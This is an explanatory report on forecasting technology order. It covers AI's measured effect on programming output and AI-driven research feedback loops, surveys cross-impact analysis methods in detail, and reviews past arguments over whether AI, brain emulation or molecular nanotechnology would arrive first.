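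### AI and software

Programmers adopted AI early, and they leave detailed records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, to agents that carry out a whole task by themselves. For developers who used all the generations of tools, the combined effect was:

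| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do after the code is written, such as reviewing it and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean the two have to be combined in fixed proportions. Extra code is therefore of limited use without more people to do the remaining work.

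Amdahl's formula gives a rough limit on how much faster coding can increase releases. If commits measure coding speed, a 2.8-fold increase in commits and a 1.3-fold increase in releases imply that coding was about 36 per cent of the work. Instant coding would then raise releases only 1.6-fold. The limit would be higher if AI also took over reviewing.

The number of new apps has risen in Apple's and Google's app stores, as has the number of new extensions for the Chrome browser. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, and a growing share have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, where AI might have a larger effect. Developers also chose when to adopt AI tools, so the comparison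 is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, although the team found no sign that adopters were already improving faster than other developers.

The effect looks smaller across all programmers, including those who don't use AI. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which accompanies their dataset, puts the resulting rise in code contributions at 3.6 per cent. But in a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues published in 2025, experienced developers worked 19 per cent more slowly with early AI tools.

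### AI and AI research

AI can also speed up its own development. Such feedback starts well before AI can do nearly any intellectual work, so it can alter the order in which AI and other technologies arrive. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Researchers find better algorithms, which need less computing for the same result.
2. With the same amount of computing, developers can then train more capable models.
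3. These models make research more productive, which leads to still better algorithms.

The feedback loop between research effort, algorithmic efficiency and capability can keep progress accelerating without more researchers or computing from outside if the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

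They estimate that the first quantity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale. The index has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute has grown by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold for the second quantity is therefore 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

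Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's researchers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive, according to the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the whole gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If productivity only doubled, the estimate would fall to about 4 per cent a point.

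The conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a fourfold productivity gain would be enough. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains over Opus 4.8 in coding and scientific reasoning, but test scores alone can't settle the matter, because the calculation depends on how much more research people complete with the better model.

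Some evidence from inside AI companies supports the expectation of strong acceleration. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It probably would not have allowed this if the systems were of little use. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Demirer and colleagues also found that each generation of coding tools added to the effect of the one before. If AI takes over the steps that now slow projects down, past bottlenecks will be a poor guide to the speed of future projects.

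The main counterargument is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing. In 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A laboratory with ten times as many ideas but the same number of chips will have to leave most of those ideas untested. AI may also improve some algorithms and not others. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if the improved process comes to need no computing. Progress would therefore speed up for a while and then stall.

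AI might also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at other things, because code and algorithms are easy to check automatically and most experiments on living tissue are not. AI could then speed up its own arrival much more than that of brain emulation or nanotechnology. So far, AI's effect on the wider economy seems small. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

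In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, two researchers who co-wrote the paper review the possible bottlenecks and find no overwhelming evidence for any of them. They don't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and they describe their calibration as a loose first draft.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies another limit, which is how long each cycle of the loop takes. Suppose each cycle doubles AI's capability and takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, capability can't double more than once a month. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, but it would be exponential and never reach infinity.

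### Drug trials

In drug development, the slow steps are the trials in patients. Suppose a new drug takes four years of laboratory work and eight years of human trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, which is only about 1.4 times faster. Trials of drugs meant to slow Alzheimer's disease often last 18 months, because doctors need that long to see whether treated patients decline more slowly than the others.

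AI could help more by choosing better drugs to test. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI raised that to two in ten, companies could bring twice as many drugs to market with the same number of trials, although each successful drug would take as long as before. The first effective treatment for a disease would also probably arrive earlier, since fewer attempts would fail first.

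Covid-19 vaccines show that faster design can make little difference when later steps are slow, but that those steps can sometimes be shortened a lot. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, and the United States authorised it on 18 December. Instant design would have saved only a few days out of eleven months. But the trials took far less time than usual. Governments paid companies to overlap the phases and to make doses before the results were in, and infections were so common that the trials quickly showed whether the vaccine worked.

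## Cross-impact analysis of technologies that affect each other

Cross-impact analysis is a family of methods for combining judgements about how technologies affect each other. The net effect is hard to work out by eye if, for example, AI and brain research help each other but also compete for chips. The forecaster estimates how likely each event is and how strongly it affects the others, then calculates adjusted probabilities that account for those effects.

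### From a parlour game to a computer program

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the cross-impact method in 1966 and used it in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotional gift. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls that each card described a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events, for example by raising one by 10 per cent and lowering another by 15 per cent. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, though sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would help bring about the one they wanted.

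Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, turned the game into a computer program in 1968. It works as follows:

1. The analysts list events that may happen by a certain date and give each an initial probability.
2. For every pair, they judge whether the first event would make the second more or less likely, how strongly, and after what delay.
3. The program picks an event at random and compares its probability with a random number to decide whether it happens.
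4. If it happens, the program adjusts the probabilities of the other events.
5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has decided every event, which completes one run.
6. After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its new probability.

The adjustment formula appears in Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*. With its terms rearranged, it is

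*P*′ = *P* + *kS* × ((*t* − *t*ⱼ)/*t*) × *P*(1 − *P*)

Here *P* is the event's old probability, *P*′ the new one and *S* the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. The sign *k* is +1 for a helpful influence and −1 for a harmful one. (Schindler reverses these signs in print, but his numerical example works only with the signs given here.) The forecast covers the next *t* years, and the influencing event happens after *t*ⱼ years. The strongest helpful influence raises a 20 per cent probability to 36 per cent if it comes immediately and to 28 per cent if it comes halfway through the period.

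The term *P*(1 − *P*) keeps the result between 0 and 1, but Selwyn Enzer, an early critic, objected that it restricts the possible change too much. The largest possible rise is from 50 to 75 per cent, and an event with a probability of 1 per cent can't rise above about 2 per cent. That is a flaw in a method for forecasting technology, where one breakthrough can make a remote possibility likely.

Enzer and later Gordon therefore multiplied the odds, *P*/(1 − *P*), instead. An event with a 20 per cent probability has odds of 1 to 4. An influence that multiplies the odds by 20 makes them 5 to 1, a probability of 83 per cent.

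Gordon and Hayward tried their program on a past decision, the deployment of the American Minuteman nuclear missile, and on the future of transport. They made the estimates for both cases themselves and ran the program a thousand times. Even a perfect match with history would have been weak evidence in the missile case, because they knew the United States had deployed the missile when they chose the numbers. In the transport case, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other way of travelling. This rise followed from their estimates, so it was not independent evidence that anyone would build the trains.

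The random order of events also affects the results. In Gordon's worked example about the chemical industry, the experts give declining returns on conventional research a 20 per cent probability, which falls to 5 per cent if computers take over much of the research. When he made the computer event certain and ran the program, the probability of declining returns fell only to 13 per cent. This is probably because in about half the runs the program determined whether returns would decline before it reached the computer event, and so used the original 20 per cent. Using each probability half the time would give an average of 12.5 per cent.

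Gordon and Hayward partly dealt with this by marking some events as necessary predecessors of others and deciding the predecessors first. A forecaster comparing technologies therefore has to put the order of arrival into the simulation as an assumption, because drawing events at random won't reveal it.

The precision of the results also depends on the number of runs. Schindler cites an analysis by Johnson, who concluded that the results stabilize after about 50 runs. But at that point the standard error for an event with a 20 per cent probability is still about 6 percentage points, larger than most of the shifts in Gordon's chemical example. A thousand runs reduce it to about 1.3 points.

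### What the probability rules allow

Suppose an expert thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that software able to trace neurons without human checking will arrive by 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that a complete wiring map of a mouse brain will exist by then. The expert also thinks that the chance of the map would be 80 per cent if the software arrived.

These three numbers cannot all be correct. Out of 100 imagined futures, the software arrives in 50 and the map in 30. Even if all 30 futures with the map also have the software, the probability of the map given the software is only 30/50, or 60 per cent. An answer of 80 per cent would require 40 futures with both, but only 30 have the map.

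In general, the conditional probability has to satisfy

(*P*(A) + *P*(B) − 1)/*P*(A) ≤ *P*(B given A) ≤ *P*(B)/*P*(A)

and it must also lie between 0 and 1. If the expert revises the answer to 50 per cent, the software and the map arrive together in 25 futures. That leaves 5 futures with a map among the 50 without the software, so the probability of B without A must be 10 per cent. The expert isn't free to choose it separately.

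Enzer had the computer repair contradictions by making the smallest change that restored consistency. In this case it would cut 80 per cent to 60 per cent. But at 60 per cent every future with a map also has the software, which makes the software a strict prerequisite. The expert may not believe that, and might prefer to raise the map's overall probability to 40 per cent or more. Gordon argued that only the participants can decide which of their judgements to change, and he considered what they learn by doing so one of the method's main benefits.

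These limits apply only if the initial probabilities already account for the other events. An analyst can instead estimate how likely each event would be if none of the others happened, and let the program add their influence. Mixing the two approaches counts the same influence twice. Gordon and Hayward's first program could count influence twice in this way because it adjusted probabilities when an event happened but not when it didn't.

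With the expert's revised numbers, the software raises the map's probability from 30 to 50 per cent, and the map raises the software's from 50 to 83 per cent. If the cross-impact program makes no adjustment when an event fails to happen, the map ends up at 35 per cent and the software at 55 per cent, without any new information. If the program also lowers each probability when the other event fails to happen, the probabilities stay at 30 and 50 per cent.

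A matrix can break the rules even when every entry lies within its limits. The chance that A and B both happen is *P*(A) × *P*(B given A), but it is also *P*(B) × *P*(A given B), so the two products must be equal. Gordon's chemical example has five events and 20 conditional probabilities, and all 20 are within the limits. Yet in eight of the ten pairs the two products differ, as some of them show:

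| Pair of events | Chance of both, from the first event | Chance of both, from the second event |
|---|---|---|
| Plastics use grows sixfold; government intervenes more in innovation | 4.5% | 2% |
| Government intervenes more in innovation; returns on research decline | 8% | 3% |
| Computers take over much research; returns on research decline | 1.25% | 10% |
| Plastics use grows sixfold; industry expands into textiles | 1.5% | 1.5% |

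One defence of such numbers is that the experts were answering a different question. Two other critics, Mitchell and Tydeman, reported that people often read "if A occurs" as "if A occurs first". The chance of declining returns after computers have taken over is a different quantity from the chance of declining returns in all futures where computers take over at some point, so the two products need not match. This reading is reasonable, and perhaps better for technologies, where the order matters. But the limits on conditional probabilities don't hold for it either, so an analyst who adopts it loses the main check on the matrix.

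### Fitting one distribution to inconsistent judgements

Ahti Salo of Aalto University in Finland and three co-authors proposed a stricter version in 2021. They define the effect of one event on another as a multiplier:

*C* = *P*(A given B)/*P*(A)

The multiplier equals *P*(A and B)/(*P*(A)*P*(B)), which stays the same if A and B are swapped. In the example of the software and the map, it is 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, in both directions. Experts therefore need to judge each pair only once. They give a lower and an upper limit for each multiplier, and a computer calculates which scenario probabilities fit within all the limits. A planner can then see whether the risk would be acceptable even in the worst case. However, the experts' statements have to be consistent, and checking that they are becomes difficult when there are many events.

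Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, drop this requirement. They allow each uncertain factor to have several outcomes and define a scenario as one outcome for every factor. To illustrate the problem, they use an imaginary island choosing between nuclear power, renewable energy and storage. The multipliers in the example's matrix look sensible, but the probabilities they imply for the combinations of nuclear and renewable power add up to 1.014 instead of 1.

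The method looks for the proper probability distribution closest to the experts' judgements. The computer starts with the outcomes of one factor and their probabilities. It then adds a second factor and chooses the conditional probabilities that best match the judged multipliers, by minimising the sum of the squared differences. Each outcome's overall probability must stay exactly as the experts estimated it. The computer adds the remaining factors one at a time in the same way. This gives a probability even for scenarios so rare that they might never appear in a thousand runs of a simulation.

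Roponen and Salo applied the method to the Finnish Defence Forces' use of 3D printing up to 2035. A panel of specialists chose 11 factors, including printing speed, printing cost, regulation and the military's access to digital design files. Each factor had three possible outcomes, which gives 3¹¹, or 177,147, scenarios. The specialists scored effects from −3 to 3, representing multipliers from one third to three. Some of the scores were impossible. For example, stable growth of the industry was scored as making one outcome for printing cost more likely and none less likely, but the probabilities of the three outcomes must add up to one.

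The fitted distribution gave a 41 per cent probability that 3D printing would have no major role in supplying spare parts in either peace or crisis. The most likely combination of the seven factors outside the military had a probability of 8.6 per cent. If those factors were independent, the specialists' estimates would give that combination only 1.2 per cent, so the judged effects of the factors on each other made it about seven times as likely. Small changes in many multipliers could therefore change the result considerably.

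The scoring scale also imposes a limit like the one Enzer had criticised. The specialists gave printed spare parts a 1 per cent chance of becoming crucial in peacetime, and no single influence could raise that above 3 per cent. But a score of 3 for an outcome with a 50 per cent probability would imply a probability of 150 per cent.

Even a complete and consistent matrix doesn't determine the probability of every scenario. For 11 factors with three outcomes each, there are 495 multipliers to judge but 177,147 scenario probabilities to find, and usually many sets of scenario probabilities fit the judgements equally well. Suppose three events each have a 50 per cent probability, and whether one happens doesn't change the probability of any other one. If they are fully independent, the probability that all three happen is one in eight. But if the third happens exactly when the first two both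 happen or both fail, it is one in four, and every pairwise judgement is still correct. Roponen and Salo's software starts from equal probabilities and tends to stay close to them. They consider this appropriate when the experts have said nothing more, but it means the software's settings partly determine each scenario's probability.

*Technology forecasting with a probabilistic cross-impact method* (Laurila, 2023), a bachelor's thesis from Aalto, uses the same technique to forecast civilian and military drones in Finland in 2040. Experts judged seven factors with three possible outcomes each, which makes 2,187 scenarios. In the most likely scenario, drones are a cheap, mass-produced product that nearly everyone owns, under some regulation, and they can carry twice as much as today's drones. Military drones in this scenario are hard to detect but cheap to destroy, and they steer themselves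 under human supervision.

This scenario has a probability of 2.95 per cent, about twice what it would be if the factors were independent. The ten most likely scenarios have a combined probability of only about 15 per cent, so the future will probably match none of them. But they share many features, and a planner can more safely rely on these than on any complete scenario.

Laurila also concludes that the military factors influenced the civilian ones more than the reverse. The calculation can't show which factor causes the other to change, because a multiplier is the same in both directions. The network shows how the probabilities move when one outcome is fixed.

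### Cross-impact balances

Cross-impact balances, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, use scores instead of probabilities. Experts list the possible states of each factor and score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other factors, typically from −3 to 3. A scenario combines one state of each factor. To test it, the analyst adds up the scores that each possible state receives from the scenario's states for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the one in the scenario.

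For example, suppose there are three factors: electric cars are common or rare, charging points are dense or sparse, and batteries are cheap or expensive. Common cars get a score of 2 from dense charging, −2 from sparse charging, 3 from cheap batteries and −3 from expensive ones. Rare cars get the opposite scores. Dense charging and cheap batteries each get 2 from common cars and −2 from rare cars, while sparse charging and expensive batteries get the opposite.

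A scenario with common cars, sparse charging and cheap batteries passes the test for cars, since common cars score −2 + 3 = 1 and rare cars score −1. It fails the test for charging because common cars favour dense charging. Only two of the eight possible combinations pass every test: common cars with dense charging and cheap batteries, and rare cars with sparse charging and expensive batteries.

The method found two futures that could sustain themselves, but it doesn't show whether one is more likely than the other. Roponen and Salo consider such methods easy to use and well suited to exploration, but point out that an analyst can't combine the results with a probabilistic risk assessment. Consistency alone also may not be enough to make a scenario plausible.

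In 2012 Vanessa Schweizer and Elmar Kriegler used cross-impact balances to check the storylines behind a widely used set of greenhouse-gas scenarios. The storylines varied widely in consistency, and the set under-represented futures in which development depends heavily on carbon. Checking storylines is probably the method's best use for technologies too, because a writer who starts with a favourite story may never consider a different combination of developments that is just as consistent.

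### Causes and three-way effects

When experts say that technology B is more likely if technology A is developed, they may mean that A would help to cause B, or only that the two tend to occur together. Suppose cheap computing has a 50 per cent chance of arriving. A and B each have an 80 per cent chance if it arrives and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't, and neither affects the other. B then has a 50 per cent chance overall, but a 68 per cent chance given A. If a government funds A without making computing cheaper, B's chance stays at 50 per cent, but a cross-impact program that treats the 68 per cent as an effect of A will show B becoming more likely.

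Roponen and Salo reply that their multipliers are not meant to show causes. They give the example of a smoke alarm and a heat alarm, which tend to go off together although neither sets off the other. This is a good answer if the aim is to find the probability of a scenario, which requires only correlation, but it doesn't help with decisions.

Roponen and Salo found in their model that printed spare parts had practically no chance of becoming important if the Defence Forces had very limited access to design files. They therefore recommended that the military start collecting the files soon if it wants to print parts. The causal reading is safe here because everyone knows that a printer needs a file, not because the matrix established it.

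Pairwise judgements also miss effects that depend on two conditions at once, as when a technology needs two prerequisites. Suppose that brain emulation arrives if and only if researchers have both a good enough scan and a good enough model, and that each has an independent 50 per cent chance. Emulation then has a 25 per cent probability, or odds of 1 to 3. Knowing that one prerequisite is present raises the probability to 50 per cent, which triples the odds to 1 to 1. A program that applies both effects triples the odds twice, to 3 to 1, and so gives emulation a 75 per cent probability when both prerequisites are present, although the correct figure is 100 per cent.

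An analyst could ask about such combinations directly, but the number of questions grows quickly. With *n* events, there are *n*² − *n* pairwise judgements, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warned that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high". Asking how every two events jointly affect a third would add 360 questions for ten events and 29,640 for forty. Roponen and Salo reduce the work by judging each pair once and leaving out pairs where knowing about one event gives the experts no further information about the other. They could also add a few three-way effects by hand. That should be enough when the analyst already knows which prerequisites work only in combination, but it won't reveal combinations nobody has thought of.

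The effort involved may partly explain why few people use the method. Turoff and Bañuls (2011), in *Major Extensions to Cross-Impact Analysis*, described a revival of the method, especially for complex situations such as emergencies, and combined it with a technique for mapping the structure of a system. But Panula-Ontto (2016), in *AXIOM Method for Cross-Impact Modeling and Analysis*, found that futures researchers rarely used or understood cross-impact analysis, and blamed a lack of practical software, unclear documentation and the limitations of existing versions. He had a reason to stress these faults because he was presenting his own alternative.

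### Whether consistent numbers are accurate

The expert who gave the software a 50 per cent chance and the map 30 per cent could consistently say that the map has a 50 per cent chance with the software and 10 per cent without it. Another expert with the same initial estimates could just as consistently reverse those last two figures, treating the software as a serious obstacle to the map rather than a great help. A consistency check can show that an expert has made a mistake, but not which of two consistent experts is right.

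Gordon conceded that the method, at least in some uses, relies on the "unproved" assumption that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than initial ones. He still thought the exercise was usually illuminating, because a contradiction or a surprising result forces researchers to re-examine their views. That may be true even if the final probabilities are no better than the initial ones, so it is a reason to use the matrix for discussion, but it doesn't justify trusting the output.

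A fair test would record both sets of probabilities in advance and later compare them with what happened. The conditional judgements are harder to test, because a judgement about what follows from event A can be scored only if A happens. If ten events each have a 30 per cent probability, only about 27 of the 90 judgements will be testable, and each of those can be compared with only one outcome. Testing would therefore require many matrices, preferably with dates only a few years ahead.

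### Putting arrival dates into the matrix

Most of these methods address whether an event will happen by a certain date, but a forecaster comparing technologies wants to know which will arrive first. Panula-Ontto considers the poor treatment of time a significant drawback of the most widely used versions. If AI and brain emulation both happen by 2060 in a run, the result doesn't show which came first, because the order in which the program decides them doesn't represent the order in which they arrive.

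Roponen and Salo's version offers a way around this because a factor's outcomes can be periods. A forecaster could give each of three technologies three outcomes: arrival before 2040, arrival between 2040 and 2060, and arrival later or never. That makes 27 scenarios and 27 multipliers, which a small group of experts could judge in an afternoon. But if the three outcomes are equally likely and the technologies are independent, any two technologies have the same outcome a third of the time, and the matrix doesn't show their order. With ten equally likely periods, this happens only a tenth of the time, but the experts have to judge 300 multipliers, many of which depend on differences of a few years that nobody can estimate.

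## The dispute over the order of AI, brain emulation and nanotechnology

People who argued over whether AI, brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology would come first usually did so in prose and rarely put numbers in a matrix. They often argued at the same time about which technology would arrive first and which should. The safest order may be unlikely, so an answer to the second question isn't evidence about the first. The main arguments date from 1986 to 2017, long enough ago to compare them with events up to late 2026.

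### AI and nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler argued that AI would help people build molecular nanotechnology. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, summarised the argument in a 2009 post for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced molecular machinery would be too complex for human designers.
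2. Software could design it, even software that falls well short of human intelligence.
3. Automated design would therefore make complex nanosystems possible.

If this is right, some AI comes before advanced nanotechnology, but only as design software. The argument does not show whether AI that can do nearly any intellectual work would also come first.

Hall thought that the prediction about design software had come true so early that people took it for granted. In the 1990s he had written a program that designed a microprocessor from a description of its instruction set. This supports the second step for computer chips, but chipmakers already had factories that could make what the software designed. Nobody had a factory for molecular machines, so better designs could not bring them much closer.

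Proteins provide a better test, since Drexler proposed in 1981 that engineered proteins could serve as early molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory measurements could, and biologists now use neural networks to design proteins that don't occur in nature. So software does help people design molecular structures they couldn't design by hand. But nobody has built molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, and *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) noted that it might not be feasible.

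Hall also gave dates, putting "real AI" about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that. The post can be dated to 2009 because it describes the first Foresight conference, held in 1989, as twenty years past and the Singularity Summit, a meeting about advanced AI, as about to open. He therefore expected AI in about 2019 and nanotechnology in about 2029.

He attributed these dates to his intuition and gave no calculation. He argued that both technologies would arrive eventually. He said each field had started from a clear vision and money had then drawn most researchers into near-term applications, but people would try everything, so somebody would eventually reach the original goal. This reasoning applies equally to both fields, so it can't explain why one should arrive ten years before the other.

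Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked which order would be better. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) makes this argument:

1. "Friendly" AI, meaning AI that reliably acts for people's good, would help people deal with the dangers of nanotechnology.
2. Nanotechnology would not help anyone make AI friendly.
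3. Nanotechnology could provide enormously powerful computers, which would reduce the theory needed to build AI without making it any easier to build safely.
4. All else being equal, friendly AI should therefore come first.

Suppose AI carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe and nanotechnology 20 per cent, and friendly AI would cut the nanotechnology risk to 2 per cent. The chance of avoiding both catastrophes is then 0.7 × 0.98, or 69 per cent, if AI comes first, and 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, if nanotechnology does. If nanocomputers also raise the risk from AI to 40 per cent, the chance with nanotechnology first falls to 48 per cent.

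The argument is weaker if developing nanotechnology first would give researchers extra time to reduce the risk from AI. If they halved that risk to 15 per cent, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 68 per cent, about the same as with AI first. Yudkowsky sets this possibility aside with the phrase "all else being equal".

His conclusion states which order he prefers, so people could accept it and still expect nanotechnology first. Only the third premise helps with forecasting, because it implies that if nanotechnology arrived early, AI would arrive sooner too.

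### Brain emulation and AI

People who thought emulation might arrive before AI argued that it needs little theory. The Oxford Martin School's *Workshop* (2007), the notice for a meeting on emulation, calls it a formidable problem but one with a well-defined goal, which people could apparently reach by extrapolating current technology. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) thought emulation would require very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

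The argument for emulation arriving first adds a claim about AI:

1. Emulation needs better scanners, cell models and computers, and researchers are already improving all three.
2. AI needs insight into how intelligence works, and nobody can schedule an insight.
3. Emulation will therefore arrive in due course, while AI may be stuck for a long time.

But a technology with a more predictable date does not necessarily come sooner, because an unpredictable insight may come early. Suppose a forecaster expects emulation in 2060 with a standard deviation of 10 years and AI in 2070 with a standard deviation of 30 years. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, AI still has a 38 per cent chance of coming first. It has a 16 per cent chance of arriving before 2040, compared with about 2 per cent for emulation.

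The first premise is also doubtful, because the hardest part of emulation is now turning a scan into a working model, and that depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule either.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, rejected the second premise. According to the Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, he held that brain science and computing were advancing fast enough for people to understand the brain and be able to emulate it by 2029. The brain science half of his forecast was much less secure, because understanding of the brain has no scale comparable to computing power per dollar, which has a long record that he could extrapolate.

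Yudkowsky argued that AI would come before brain emulation because of what emulation requires. In a longer online version of his chapter, he reasoned that anyone able to scan and run a whole brain would have far more computing power than AI needs, and that neuroscientists would by then have spent years studying detailed pictures of working circuits. He therefore found it implausible that someone would upload a person and safely raise that person's intelligence before anyone built AI.

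Yudkowsky was in effect claiming that emulation requires everything AI requires. If so, the last prerequisite for AI can't arrive after the last one for emulation. The claim depends on whether detailed brain data would give people the insight they need to build AI. If it wouldn't, they could have a working emulation and still not know how to build a mind from scratch. Yudkowsky also set a higher threshold for emulation than for AI, since he required the uploaded person to become far more intelligent and stay sane. An emulation that only matched the original person could arrive much earlier.

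### Technology coupling

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom examined technology coupling, the tendency of work on one technology to lead to another. The second technology may be a necessary precursor of the first, or an obvious next step that people would find hard to resist.

His main example links emulation to neuromorphic AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular brain accurately enough to count as an emulation. He contrasts it with synthetic AI, which programmers design with little or no help from biology. The argument is:

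1. On the way to emulation, researchers will collect a great deal of brain anatomy and build better models of the cortex.
2. AI developers can use parts of this knowledge long before it is complete enough for an emulation.
3. Work on emulation will therefore probably produce neuromorphic AI first.
4. Neuromorphic AI is more dangerous than synthetic AI, because developers could make it work without understanding why it works.
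5. People who pursue emulation because they consider it safest may therefore end up with the most dangerous of the three.

History supports the second step. The first artificial neurons came from work on the anatomy of the brain, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, drew on behaviourist psychology. But these were simple ideas, and a detailed map of the cortex might not be as useful. Bostrom himself considered the strength of the coupling debatable.

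Even a moderate coupling between technologies can change which is most likely to arrive first. Suppose synthetic and neuromorphic AI each have a 4 per cent chance of arriving in any year, and emulation has a 2 per cent chance. Treated as continuous rates, these give synthetic and neuromorphic AI a 40 per cent chance each of coming first, and emulation 20 per cent. If a large programme of brain research doubles the rates for both neuromorphic AI and emulation, neuromorphic AI's chance of coming first rises by ten percentage points to 50 per cent, while emulation's rises by only five, to 25 per cent.

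*What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, contains an objection to the third step. One reader argued that going from simulated neurons to neuromorphic AI should be about as hard as going from transistors to ordinary AI. Another replied that evolution has already shaped neurons for intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts before the whole. These are good reasons to think that neurons are a better starting point than transistors, but they don't show that the rest of the work would be short. Researchers now have complete wiring maps of adult fruit-fly brains, but the leading AI systems did not come from them.

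The workshop's report gave a roughly 14 per cent chance of a "win", meaning a good long-term outcome, if synthetic AI came first. This figure assumes that order of arrival and does not estimate how likely the order is. The participants advised against speeding up emulation technology, mainly because they thought this would, if anything, make superintelligence arrive sooner. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how their judgements were collected.

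Estimates of the order may also be conditional. For example, an expert might give neuromorphic AI an 80 per cent chance of preceding emulation, provided that one of the two arrives before synthetic AI. If that condition has a 40 per cent chance of being met, neuromorphic AI has only a 32 per cent chance of coming first of all three.

### Neural probes

Daniel Eth accepted that neuromorphic AI was the most dangerous of the three, but thought that one kind of brain research could favour emulation over it. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compared what each route requires:

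| Requirement | Synthetic AI | Neuromorphic AI | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Needed | Needed | Needed, probably in larger amounts than for neuromorphic AI |
| AI research | Needed | Helps indirectly | Helps indirectly |
| Neuroscience | Not needed | Needed, mainly general principles | Needed, mainly details |
| Nanoscale neural probes | Not needed | Helpful | Very probably needed |

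All three routes need hardware, so a forecaster can't tell from rapid chip improvement alone which will arrive first. Nanotechnology's role in this comparison is to provide new chip materials and probes small enough to record activity inside living brain cells. These are far more modest than molecular nanotechnology, so they could come before emulation and molecular nanotechnology could come long after it.

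Eth concluded that emulation would probably need nanoscale probes. Much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at the synapses, the junctions between them, and it involves about 200 less common signalling chemicals as well as the ten or so common ones. Electron microscopes show the structure of dead tissue but not brain activity. MRI scanners work on living people but can't resolve such small details, and electrodes that measure single cells reach too few of them. Neuromorphic AI could be built without the probes, because its developers need only general principles and can fill the gaps with their own algorithms.

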